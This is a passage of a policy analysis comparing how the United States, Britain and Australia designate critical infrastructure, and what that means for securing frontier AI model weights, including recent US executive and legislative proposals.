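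Agencies may also compete to lead an AI sector. ARI wants CISA to lead it, which already leads eight sectors and has experience with problems that affect several of them. Hayden predicted that agencies would fight over the role, and the Commerce and Treasury departments already have prominent roles in AI policy. In November the White House was promoting an AI task force without mentioning CISA. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts worried the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

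Much of the attraction of designation is free federal help, and CISA now has less of it to offer. The agency has lost about a third of its staff under President Trump and has cut back its support for infrastructure operators, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). These cuts weaken the case for designation unless Congress provides more money.

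The label is also too broad to show what matters most. ARI's sector would include chip factories, cloud platforms and every model developer, from the invented company to a start-up with one harmless product. ARI partly addresses this by proposing that the government identify and prioritize "systemically important entities" within the sector. That would rank companies, but a security team would still have to work out whether its company's model weights matter more than its computing cluster. Planners had the same difficulty with CISA's list of 55 functions, which was unranked.

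Designation could help the invented company identify a shared substation, get a warning about a foreign intelligence service or arrange emergency repairs. It would do little about an administrator who can copy the weights without help, so an executive who cited the designation as proof that the weights were secure would mislead the board.

### Britain's data centres and Australia's register

Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, placing them alongside energy and water. The government set up a team to watch for threats and coordinate its response to emergencies, and promised operators better access to its security experts. As in the United States, the designation created no security duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, set out legal duties for data centres with a capacity of at least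 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts for those that serve only their owner.

The invented company's 140-megawatt training cluster would easily exceed either threshold, while a group of 11 accelerators that holds a complete copy of the company's model draws only about 15 kilowatts. A power threshold is sensible for deciding which outages could disrupt the country, but it would miss a small site from which someone could steal the weights.

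Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act describes the classes of asset that count as critical, and the government keeps a confidential register of these assets that records who owns and runs each one. Depending on the class, owners may also have to maintain a written risk management programme and report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours.

Since 2021 these classes have included data storage and processing, but mainly when a company provides them as a service to governments or to other critical infrastructure. A cluster that a developer used only to train its own models would probably not be covered, though a smaller one that processed government records could be. The test is based on who would lose a service, so, like the British label, it largely does not account for the harm that a stolen model could do.

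In Australia, the responsible minister can declare the most important assets to be "systems of national significance". The government can then require their owners to carry out vulnerability assessments and practise responding to attacks. The law thus identifies important assets before requiring these assessments, and it reserves the most demanding work for a short list. An American AI law could use the same structure and add a class for the weights of dangerous models.

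### Federal policy in December 2026

By early December 2026 the Trump administration had apparently not designated AI as critical infrastructure or publicly ruled out doing so. The decision is the president's and doesn't require Congress. Some recent executive documents use "super intelligence" where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence", so a company watching for a designation needs to look for both terms.

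An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June took a narrower approach. It told officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and to label models above a certain threshold "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency controls the label, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026). The order also rules out using its provisions to justify mandatory licences or approval before release.

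Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Prepares Wave of AI Initiatives Following New Executive Order*. A company that agrees should add the government's testers to its inventory and, where possible, let them use the model through an interface instead of sending them the weights.

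This label comes closer to ranking assets than a sector designation would, because it picks out individual models by what they can do. But it doesn't cover compute or insights, and a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might not qualify. Developers also can't see the classified threshold when they set their protection targets. Mondaq's *New AI Executive Order Calls For Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the voluntary arrangement could become the basis for stronger oversight, which some commentators fear and others consider overdue.

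Months later, on 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its framework, so outsiders were unsure which models it covered and whether developers could also share them with foreign governments. He called the arrangement a de facto licensing system, despite the order's wording. Developers may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from a government that is also an important customer.

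US Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act on 22 October. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to work with companies on voluntary standards for detecting and preventing the imitation of models through distillation. It would also bring AI companies and infrastructure operators together to write voluntary standards for using AI in cyber defence. As MeriTalk describes the bill, its model protection standards would cover only distillation, not bribed employees or stolen checkpoints.

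The bill's timetable is also slow. NIST would have 180 days to begin discussions on protecting models and a year to publish the standards once they were developed, but the bill sets no deadline for developing them. The House referred the bill to its science committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Two proposals from November would give the government a much larger role. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) calls for official hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish them within six months, and independent examiners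 inside the companies would check the safeguards. The levels would rank models by consequence and leave companies less room to understate the danger. Six months is ambitious, though, given how long federal agencies took to agree on what "critical" meant for their own assets.

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, *Just Security*, 30 November 2026) argues that the U.S. government should treat the security of leading AI developers as its own national security responsibility, because private companies should not be left to decide how much protection is enough. The economic case for this is good where a theft would mostly harm people outside the company. But the government would then have to decide which assets to protect, and it would depend on developers to tell it where those assets are.
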